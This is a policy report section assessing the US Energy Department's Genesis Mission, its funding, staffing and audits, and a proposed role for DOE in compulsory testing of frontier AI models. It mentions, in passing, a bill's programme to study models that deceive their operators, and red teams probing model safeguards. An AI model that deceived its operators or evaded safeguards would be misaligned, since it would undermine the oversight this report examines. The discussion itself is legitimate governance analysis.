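The Genesis Mission is a better test of speed because the president set dates for it. The White House's *Executive Order 14363*, signed on 24 November 2025, compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. It makes the energy secretary responsible for an "American Science and Security Platform" meant to combine the laboratories' supercomputers, government data, AI models and automated laboratories. The president's science adviser leads the mission overall. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, runs it day to day.

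| Due date | What the order required | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | Send the White House at least 20 scientific challenges | DOE published 26 by 13 February |
| 22 February (90 days) | Identify the computing power available | The order did not require a public report |
| 24 March (120 days) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more securely | No public report required; by November, teams had prepared hundreds of datasets |
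| 22 July (240 days) | Review laboratories that could run experiments under AI direction | No public report required |
| 21 August (270 days) | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | DOE showed a recorded demonstration on 22 July |
| 24 November (one year) | Report on progress and results | The report goes to the president |

DOE may have met the first deadline in the Genesis Mission order, even though Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) appeared three weeks after it. The deadline was for the secretary to send the list to the White House, which then had 30 days to review it. DOE identified 26 challenges, more than the order required.

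Three of the other deadlines concern internal work, so outsiders can't easily tell whether DOE met them. The order also made many duties depend on available funding, and it required the secretary only to "seek" to provide the demonstration. An agency could therefore fail to achieve the purpose of several deadlines without clearly missing any.

The order told the secretary to write standard partnership agreements, decide who would own discoveries, set strict cybersecurity standards for outside collaborators, and vet everyone who wanted access to the platform. It set no deadlines for this work, apart from the cybersecurity measures in the March data plan. Officials under pressure usually finish tasks with deadlines first, and here those were mostly the tasks that expanded the mission.

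### The July summit

DOE presented the Genesis Mission platform at a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026, a month before the deadline for a demonstration. Nearly 800 people attended, according to ORISE (2026), which helped run the event. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the demonstration followed several delays and false starts, and that some of the audience were disappointed to see a recorded video.

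The video showed a researcher choosing an AI model through a "Model Access Gateway" and starting work without waiting for a purchase. Users can also access the laboratories' datasets, run simulations with AI agents, and connect their own tools. It is debatable whether this met the order's requirement for an "initial operating capability" applied to at least one challenge. FedScoop described general tools, and the director of the Savannah River laboratory was still looking forward to using the platform "as it emerges".

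The laboratories seem to have worked well together on the demonstration. Jefferson Lab's director said that many of his staff had built components, and Oak Ridge's computing chief, Gina Tourassi, said her laboratory had worked closely on it. One of the harder problems was letting people from any partner institution log in with a single identity, which Tourassi called an administrative challenge as well as a technical one. That is plausible because the 17 laboratories have different operators, and solving the problem in several months is a modest but real achievement.

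The gateway could save scientists a lot of time, since buying software through a government contractor can be slow. But officials also use the purchasing process to compare products and ask what a supplier will do with the laboratory's data. If researchers no longer make individual purchases, DOE has to make these checks once, carefully, before it adds a model to the gateway. If it does, that could be better than leaving each laboratory to make them separately.

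### Choosing 278 projects

DOE announced 278 research awards to teams from 342 institutions at the summit. It had opened the competition in March with $293 million on offer and received thousands of applications, so at most about one in seven succeeded. DOE took around four months to choose among them.

The awards came to $250 million, and the largest was $60 million over three years for work on building nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply. If that project counts towards the total, the other 277 received an average of about $690,000. Most of them went to small first-phase teams. DOE expected to announce the remaining second-phase awards, which go to larger teams for longer projects, by the middle of September.

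Making many small awards first is a sensible way to fund a new field, because DOE can see which teams do well before it commits more money. But the method depends on officials judging work in fields from chip design to fusion energy at the end of the first phase, and then ending funding for teams that have done badly. Many of those teams will have some result to show, because a scientist with a new AI tool can nearly always produce a paper.

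The order set no numerical target, but DOE later adopted the goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Progress toward that goal will be very hard to measure because there is no agreed measure of research productivity, whereas the Exascale Computing Project had a pass mark for each of its goals. Even if research did speed up, the cause might be companies' AI tools rather than the Genesis Mission.

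### The dispute over diverted research money

The mission's money comes from several places, and the official figures mix very different things.

| Amount | What it is | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| $293 million | DOE's competition for research teams | DOE |
| More than $5 billion | Commitments from about 15 federal agencies | White House |
| More than $800 million (July) | Commitments from members of the mission's consortium | DOE, from partners' reports |
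| $2.5 billion (November) | Industry's commitments to the whole mission | FedScoop |
| $1.2 billion | White House request for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027 | Budget request |
| About $467.8 million | Ceiling for Genesis work at three DOE offices in a draft Senate bill | Senate committee |

These amounts overlap, so they can't be added together. The Department of Energy (2026) included computing credits, access to AI models and scientific expertise in its $800 million. A company can value donated computing time at its retail price, which may be much more than it costs to provide. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the agencies' contributions as research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities.

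Little of the $5 billion can be new money from the executive order. The legal research group LawAI points out that an order can assign work to agencies but cannot fund it. Congress had not yet passed a fiscal year 2027 budget when the White House announced the total, so the agencies must have counted money they already had or hoped to receive.

The suspicion that Genesis takes money from other science therefore has some basis. In November 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Gil had pushed back on reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. In February, he had told FedScoop that DOE was not ordering high-energy physicists to "do AI" but asking them to think seriously about what AI meant for their field.

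"Diverting" could describe two practices. Officials might move money that Congress had approved for one field into Genesis, which budget documents should eventually show. Or programme managers might leave the money in its field but favour proposals that use AI. This would be much harder to detect and might break no rule, and Gil's remark in February does not really exclude it.

One scientist's experience shows how AI can become the easier route to funding. Riddle (2026), in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, interviewed Farren Isaacs, a genome engineer at Yale. In January, officials told him that the federal programme he had hoped would renew his grant was ending. His laboratory already designed synthetic genomes with AI, so he applied to Genesis and won an award, and he called himself fortunate. A biologist in his position who did not use AI would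 have had a weaker case. Riddle doesn't say that the earlier grant came from DOE, so this is evidence about federal science as a whole.

Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, made a similar criticism in April in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026). He welcomed the competition but worried that the president was also proposing to cut the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research at universities, by 55 percent. Presidents' proposals often fail, however. In January, *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (El País, 2026) reported that a bill the Senate had just passed largely reversed the administration's earlier science cuts.

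Congress has also been cautious about Genesis. Both chambers rejected the request for $1.2 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. In late November DOE was still operating at the previous year's funding levels under a temporary measure due to expire on 11 December. Gil said the mission was "limited by funding". When the department's total funding is fixed and the mission keeps growing, the extra money has to come from industry or from the department's other work. That makes the complaints plausible but does not prove them.

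DOE could most easily settle the dispute by publishing what each research programme spent before and after Genesis began. In February, Gil declined to say how much he expected the mission to cost. Congress therefore has less to measure Genesis against than it had for the uranium plant at Y-12, which had an approved baseline.

### One requirement out of thirteen

DOE's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence protects the laboratories' secrets and provides intelligence on nuclear and other technologies. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024) found that the intelligence office had met only one of 13 AI requirements in the intelligence law for fiscal year 2023.

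The overall count makes DOE's record look worse than it was, because DOE had primary responsibility for only two of the 13 requirements. It met one of them by appointing a senior official to oversee AI, but did not meet the other. The remaining 11 belonged to the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the country's intelligence agencies and had not yet issued most of the policies that DOE was supposed to follow.

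The DOE office owed Congress a report on its use of AI by 21 June 2023 but missed the deadline. During the audit, officials expected to finish the report in October 2024, and they later promised it before 28 February 2025, about 20 months after the deadline. It should not have been difficult to write, since it was supposed to describe the office's plans and list the resources it needed.

The auditors' interviews are more worrying than the score. Officials said they lacked money and skilled staff for AI and that their computer systems were out of date. They had not formally assessed what they needed, and their plan for new technology did not account for AI. The office's chief information officer had no experience of introducing AI and was mainly concerned with securing the network. However, the office had hired an official to lead its AI work before the law required one, and had set up a data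 science group in 2019.

The audit did not cover AI that the national laboratories build for other intelligence agencies, so it is a poor guide to what the laboratories can do. They may well be far ahead of the federal office. If so, the department could build AI systems quickly while its own officials struggled to judge them.

DOE accepted the inspector general's three recommendations, which were to finish the report, keep working on funding and train its officials. A year later, the inspector general's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) lists the audit but does not give a new score. It advises the department to set up a comprehensive AI governance framework and notes that officials were writing a strategy and compliance plan.

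### Fewer federal staff to supervise it

DOE lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025 through resignation schemes, retirements and other measures. A hiring freeze lasted from January to October. The executive order came the following month, so DOE launched its largest AI programme with about a fifth fewer federal staff than at the start of the year.

The loss was among the federal staff of the GOCO system, who write the agreements, check security and decide which projects to continue. The contractors' employees, who build the platform and run the supercomputers, are not part of the federal count. DOE could therefore keep working at the same speed for some time while losing the people who would notice problems. The department said it was prioritizing hiring for critical positions and offering incentives to fill them.

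Weak central control has already caused problems in cybersecurity. The 2025 report found that various contractors still measured their defences against outdated requirements. Some sites followed the cybersecurity directions of their local federal office but not those of DOE's chief information officer, and some officials resisted central instructions as "unfunded mandates". A platform that connects every laboratory needs common rules, even if the complaint about money may be fair, because an intruder who gets in at the weakest site may be able to reach the others.

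Gil has said that security was part of the platform from the start. He told FedScoop that his teams used AI to attack their own systems and then improved the defences. This is a good practice if they do it thoroughly, but outsiders have only his description of it.

An independent audit of the wider department by the accounting firm KPMG was less reassuring. It identified eight areas for improvement, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026). Some contracts and policies were out of date, and DOE had not fully implemented a data strategy, a risk-monitoring programme or a complete inventory of its information systems. DOE accepted all 11 recommendations. Only a summary is public, so it's unclear how serious the gaps were or whether any affected Genesis. Even so, less than two months after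 the inspector general issued the audit, which recommended completing the inventory, DOE presented a shared platform for outside companies and universities.

The mission's consortium grew from 41 outside organisations in July to about 70 by late November. DOE has a vetting centre that looks for foreign threats to its research, and officials say they sometimes remove an organisation from a project. That is some evidence that the department can refuse a partner on security grounds. It does not show that the department could turn away a major AI company because its model performed badly or its terms were poor, especially when industry has promised about five times as much as the Senate's draft would allow for the mission in a year.

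The inspector general may have less money to oversee this work. In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the Department of Energy named the "new and expanding" AI programme as one of the inspector general's priorities but proposed cutting the office's base budget to $77.4 million.

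## Arguments from this record about a frontier AI role

AI companies have worked with DOE's laboratories voluntarily. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would require every developer of very large AI models to submit them to DOE for testing. This would be a much bigger job than anything the department has done with AI so far.

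### A compulsory testing programme

The senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress on 29 September. It would cover any AI system that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same threshold. But that order never required companies to run particular tests, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The senators' bill would go further:

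1. Within 90 days of enactment, the secretary of energy sets up an evaluation programme.
2. Every developer above the threshold takes part. On request, it gives DOE the model's code, training data and weights.
3. DOE runs standardised and classified tests, using red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, it also arranges independent assessments and "blind" evaluations.
4. The developer receives a formal report on the risks DOE found.
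5. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary sends Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight based on the results, and then updates it every year.
6. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

Under the bill, a developer that refuses to take part, or releases a model without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The minimum comes to $365 million a year, which would ruin a small company but is little to one that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

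A developer complies with the bill by taking part in testing and handing over the material, and its model doesn't have to pass. DOE could conclude that a model would help terrorists and still have no power under the bill to block its release. That fits the sponsors' stated aim. In Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, Hawley said testing would leave Congress and the public better informed about the risks. However, the bill is unclear about whether a developer has "participated" before the tests are finished. If it hasn't, a slow testing programme could hold up a release for months.

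DOE cannot hold a competition for a new contractor in the 90 days the timetable allows, so it would almost certainly give the first tests to its existing laboratories. The programme would then have about nine months to produce results before the plan was due. NNSA and Anthropic, which had no legal deadline, announced a classifier for one hazard about 16 months after starting their partnership.

Other parts of the bill would make the job harder. It authorises no money and sets no security standard for the weights DOE would receive. The incidents it covers include damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets, areas in which a weapons laboratory has no special knowledge. The secretary could propose a different threshold, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

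The 2025 bill would give DOE powers over AI companies but no money. The *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a now-defunct bill in the U.S. Congress, had almost the opposite design. It would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, at least eight AI centres at the laboratories, and 500 new researchers. It also included a programme to study AI risks, including leaks of nuclear weapons information and models that deceive their operators. It placed no duty on AI companies.

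### Duties that went to other agencies

The administration has mostly chosen agencies other than the Energy Department to lead on AI safety and security. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which covers models with advanced hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to those models before the first outside partners get them.

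On 29 September, the White House announced another executive order and a voluntary accord with AI companies. The vice president said that day that the administration prefers working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). That makes a compulsory programme like the senators' unlikely under this president.

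Five days later, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work. RedState, a conservative news site, reprints his announcement in *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026). The announcement lists four leaders: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the federal personnel office. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the vice president and the treasury secretary are also members.

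The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to recommend what the government should do (RedState, *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026). At its first meeting, it asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models. Scott Kupor, a vice chair, said it was also considering how the government could independently check companies' safety claims (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, 2026). DOE could offer to do that checking. In November, the Justice Department set up its own task force on foreign misuse and fraud (Novak, *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*).

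DOE's own announcements that October were about research. It added 18 awards to the Genesis Mission, bringing the first-year total to 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). It also agreed to build biological datasets with the National Institutes of Health and Biohub, a research organisation. DOE is investing more than $500 million over five years in that work, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence* (2026).

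### The same kind of contract without DOE

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a laboratory of the type DOE uses, but under the Commerce Department. Its paper *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* calls for a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), overseen by Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to measure what models can do, find security risks and advise on export controls.

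The main reason is pay. The proposal estimates that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap on nearly all government workers, and that senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. The cap would not apply to an FFRDC's staff. The proposal also counts on researchers accepting less money for the freedom to publish.

But escaping the cap only helps if the laboratory has the money to pay more. The Federation suggests comparing its full-size version with the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. That is roughly $186,000 a person for all expenses, including salaries, buildings and computers. The federal salary cap is a little under $200,000, so a laboratory on that budget could match industry salaries for only a small part of its staff. Budgets limit DOE's contractors in the same way.

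Setting up an FFRDC from scratch would also take time. Recent ones took about 12 to 18 months, and the Federation wants this one running within two years. It proposes a smaller prototype, with dozens of staff and a budget of a few tens of millions of dollars a year, as a quicker start.

The proposal treats DOE partly as a warning, because the department's closer supervision of its laboratories led to complaints of micromanagement. It also mentions concerns that agencies renew FFRDC contracts without properly assessing alternatives. Moving the laboratory to Commerce would not automatically solve either problem. Commerce has less practice than DOE at supervising FFRDCs, since it has only one, the fourth smallest in the country. The law would still require it to have enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. Commerce has an advantage here because CAISI already tests models, whereas DOE's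 federal staff have mostly supervised buildings, weapons and research grants.

### What governance capacity means

Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divide the government's capacity to manage AI risks into three abilities:

- **Situational awareness:** monitoring what AI can do and understanding what that means for security and society.
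- **Policy agility:** changing policy quickly when risks call for a new approach.
- **Incident response:** containing the damage when something goes wrong.

The three help one another. A government that sees a danger early can write a narrower rule, and a government that learns from an accident knows better what to watch for next. Egan and colleagues want CAISI to lead work on AI risks across government, a role the senators' bill would largely give to DOE.

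These abilities only partly match the ones in DOE's record. Policy agility is about changing rules, while DOE has mainly shown that it can add tasks to a contract quickly. Situational awareness is about companies that DOE neither pays nor controls, while audits of its oversight concern contractors whose sites it owns. DOE could not get honest figures from its own contractor at Y-12, which might suggest that it would get even less from an AI company. But if DOE had the company's model, it could run the tests itself instead of relying on the company's figures. Neither Egan and colleagues nor GAO makes either inference.

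### Five tasks, five kinds of evidence

"A frontier AI role" could mean at least five different jobs. The table matches each with the most relevant evidence. The matches are this report's judgement, and no auditor or panel has made them.

| Task | Ability it mainly serves | Most relevant evidence | Least relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Situational awareness | NNSA's work with Anthropic; audits of contractors' reports on themselves | Construction overruns |
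| Hosting secured computing | Situational awareness | Supercomputer purchases; security failures at Y-12 and Los Alamos | Cleanup task orders |
| Enforcing reporting | Situational awareness and policy agility | Very little; DOE's use of fees against its own contractors is a loose guide | Supercomputer speeds |
| Responding to incidents | Incident response | The Los Alamos shutdown; the inquiry into the burst waste drum | Audits of contract awards |
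| Building models | None directly | The gap between DOE's computers and industry's; hiring and pay | Counts of safety inspections |

The evidence is thinnest on enforcement, where the senators' bill would require the most of DOE. The department does regulate some private companies. For example, it sets efficiency standards for household appliances and can fine manufacturers that break them. But a refrigerator maker has much less reason to fight a rule than an AI company whose main product is awaiting release. Federal officials would also have to do the enforcing themselves, and DOE now has far fewer of them.

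DOE's record on incidents suggests that a good response needs accurate records as well as fast reporting. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for warnings about dangerous AI abilities, similar to CRITIC, which the government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the White House. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Such a channel would help an official who knew what had happened and needed to tell the president, but not a laboratory in the position of Los Alamos in 2004, which took months to work out that its missing disks had never existed. A fast channel is probably easier to build than a reliable record of who has had access to a model.

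### Slow, dependent on contractors and far from industry

The complaint about slowness has some support, but its strength depends on the job. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a forecasting workshop that included several policy experts. Four of the 11 participants thought that very advanced AI might arrive before a slow-moving government had organised a project to build it. DOE's record suggests a similar risk of delay for work that needs a new building or a new operator. Testing could begin sooner under an existing laboratory contract, though DOE would still have to work out what to test.

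Sitaraman, a law professor, and Pascal, a former White House official, object to contracting itself. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, they argue that decades of hiring outside firms have eroded the government's ability to judge what it buys. They want the government to own data centres, build models and employ the experts directly. They considered FASST, DOE's 2024 plan for AI, too small and too reliant on private companies. The president's budget had requested $455 million for it, less than a fifth of what the 2024 bill would have authorised per year.

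Lockwood, who has worked in government supercomputing, published a harsh reply. He points to DOE's computing programmes, which rely on contractors and subcontractors and still deliver leading machines. He thinks more federal control would add rules and slow these programmes down. He also doubts that a sense of mission would attract AI experts at low salaries, since good ones can always leave for industry.

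Lockwood's argument and Sitaraman and Pascal's are partly about different people. Lockwood's evidence shows that contractors' staff at the laboratories can judge a computer supplier, while Sitaraman and Pascal worry about whether federal officials can judge the contractor. The Y-12 overrun is strong evidence for that worry, and the 2024 audit of DOE's intelligence office is weaker evidence. Hiring more capable contractors would not make federal officials better at judging them, and might widen the gap between the two.

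The third complaint is that DOE is too far from the companies that build frontier models. Egan and colleagues report that the private sector owns almost 94 percent of the computing power in the United States. Four workshop participants said that government laboratories were far behind in computing and especially in talent. Lockwood thinks competing directly with the largest companies to build models is not feasible.

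The complaint matters much less if DOE only tests models, because the Federation estimates that a laboratory could test existing models with millions of dollars of computing a year. The tests could still suffer if staff were too distant from the companies to know how they built and used their models. The bill tries to address this by letting DOE demand training details, but DOE would need staff who could understand them. Even Argonne's Rick Stevens doubted that DOE should lead on regulating AI.

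### What DOE has that others lack

Supporters can point to assets that would take another agency years to assemble. The 2024 bill's findings cite more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers at the laboratories, along with classified computers and the country's main datasets on nuclear weapons. Egan and colleagues would rather see CAISI in charge, but they agree that companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage these risks alone.

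The Energy Department's clearest advantage is its knowledge of nuclear weapons, which almost nobody else may legally have, but that knowledge applies to only one type of risk. Its security clearances are less distinctive because the NSA also has cleared staff, and the administration chose the NSA to assess hacking.

DOE's computers strengthen the case for having it test models, but the case for having it host them is harder to judge. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the research organisation RAND for the view that companies may need government help to stop determined foreign states from stealing model weights. That supports some federal role in security, but it does not show that a DOE site would be safer than a company's own. One workshop participant assumed, without offering evidence, that private contractors would have weaker cybersecurity than government laboratories. The break-in at Y-12 is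 a reason to test that assumption before moving any weights.

Benson Pham, a politics student, argues in the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* that the Genesis Mission has no way to draw on private companies' ability to build at scale. He proposes a consortium that would arrange power supplies and share computing through the laboratories, and points to wartime factories that the government owned and companies ran. DOE's recent deals with chip makers weaken his claim about Genesis, because Lux already relies partly on AMD's money. The wartime comparison is also limited, because those factories made products whose purpose everyone understood and the government was nearly the only customer.

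### Whether the High-Risk List still matters

DOE's entry on GAO's High-Risk List now covers only the largest NNSA and EM contracts and projects, so supporters have a fair reply to anyone who cites it against the department. Oak Ridge or Argonne could test AI models without coming under the listing. A testing programme would also be small, since even the Federation's full-size laboratory would have an annual cost of about a sixth of the listing's $750 million threshold.

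The reply is much less convincing for nuclear testing, where DOE has the most to offer. The weapons knowledge and the strongest classified computing are at NNSA's laboratories, whose operating contracts are worth billions of dollars a year. Supporters therefore can't cite the weapons laboratories for DOE's special expertise and the Office of Science for its good management record unless they explain how the two would work together. This argument comes from comparing GAO's listing with where the expertise is, and GAO has not applied it to AI.

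NNSA's federal staff depend on contractors' accounts of their own work, and that dependence would carry over to testing AI models. If a laboratory reported that a model had passed, a federal official would need to know which questions the testers asked, whether they tried hard enough to get around the model's safeguards, and what they left out. At Y-12, officials failed to insist on reliable answers to much simpler questions about money. This record does not show that NNSA would be bad at testing models. GAO has not criticised the agency's scientific judgement, and construction overruns are weak evidence of how well a physicist would assess a chatbot's answers.

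The Office of Science's clean record is also old, since GAO cleared the office long before DOE loosened its project rules. An AI programme would depend on how the office supervises now.

### Testing a partner's models

The laboratories would be testing models from companies they already depend on. Livermore's staff have access to Claude, for example, while NNSA, which oversees Livermore, helps Anthropic test the same family of models for dangerous answers. Other companies donate computing time or share the cost of machines. A laboratory that published a damaging result about a partner could lose access to tools its scientists use every day.

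The partnership could influence testing without anyone acting dishonestly. Testers might give a company longer to fix a fault, describe a bad result more gently, or choose not to test something that would embarrass an important supplier. Each choice could look reasonable on its own, and an auditor would find it hard to prove that the partnership had influenced any of them. No published case shows this happening at a DOE laboratory, so the concern rests on the incentives.

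The 2024 bill would have written the problem into law. It would have required the secretary to seek partnerships with private companies in every part of the new AI programme, including the study of AI risks. Its rule on partnerships protected companies' information, but no similar rule protected the independence of the tests.

FFRDC status gives the DOE laboratories only limited support for such a role. Mingyan Liu's 2026 paper for the Federation proposes that FFRDCs check the NSA's decisions about models. Liu argues that their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from the developers they would assess. All four centres the paper names already work for the Defense Department, and none is a DOE laboratory. A laboratory that runs a computer partly paid for by AMD, or one that wants private investors to finance a data centre with Nvidia chips, would have to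 show that it did not rely on money from the developers it would assess.

Cutting all ties with a company would hurt testing, because testers learn a lot from its engineers. NNSA and Anthropic needed each other to build their classifier, and Lockwood sees trust between government and industry as the only practical route to safety work on private models. A law requiring companies to hand over their models would ease this conflict, because a laboratory would not need to stay friendly with them to get access. The laboratory could still depend on the same companies for cheap computing.

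Several safeguards are available. The senators' bill calls for blind evaluations. These would work best if testers could not tell whose model they had, but experienced testers might soon recognise a familiar one. Hastings-Woodhouse wants different people to measure and manage a project's risks. Pham points to Sematech, a government-backed group of chip makers founded in the 1980s, which could not sell chips and had to accept independent audits. However, the consortium he proposes would fund research on evaluation standards under a board with a private-sector majority.

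The Atomic Energy Commission, DOE's predecessor, both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics thought the promotion weakened the regulation. When Congress abolished the commission in 1974, it gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI testing office inside DOE would put promotion and checking back under one secretary, whose department also leads the Genesis Mission. Choosing another agency would not remove every conflict, because Commerce promotes exports of American AI and the NSA applies a standard it wrote.

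### Who forecasters expect to lead

The workshop that recorded these doubts about government also produced numerical forecasts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, held the three-hour online session with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The institute asked them to assume that an American project had built an AI system by 2035 that could make AI research ten times faster. They estimated the chance that the government had led the project, meaning that it decided when to start and stop development and received the finished model.

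The average estimate was 34 percent, which they divided as follows:

| Form of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| A consortium of several laboratories or companies | 14 percent |
| One private company under contract | 9 percent |
| A single government laboratory | 4 percent |
| A company that the government takes over partway through | 4 percent |
| A company that the government compels to do the work | 3 percent |

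The 4 percent figure for a government laboratory comes closest to the case of a DOE laboratory building the system alone, because the workshop's definition included contractor-run sites such as Livermore. DOE could also join a consortium. Participants thought a consortium was more likely because it would let the government use talent from many companies without choosing a winner.

On average, participants gave a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project and a 54 percent chance that a civilian department such as DOE would. Multiplying that 54 percent by the 34 percent chance that the government leads gives about 18 percent for a project led by any civilian department, so the chance for DOE alone must be lower. The policy experts thought military or intelligence control was more likely than civilian control, at 53 percent.

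Participants who expected military control cited the purpose of such a project and the Pentagon's larger budget. Those who favoured a civilian agency cited DOE's supercomputers, its experience with public-private partnerships, and how awkward a national AI project would look inside the Defense Department. Two participants disagreed about who would really be in charge if the Pentagon helped with a project at a DOE site. That could easily become a practical question, because NNSA's laboratories already work for both departments.

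These numbers are rough. The average 90 percent range for the main question ran from 11 to 61 percent, and three hours of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. Participants forecast which agency would lead, not which would do the job best, and their reasons were largely about budgets, politics and national security. The workshop did not ask who should test models that private companies build.
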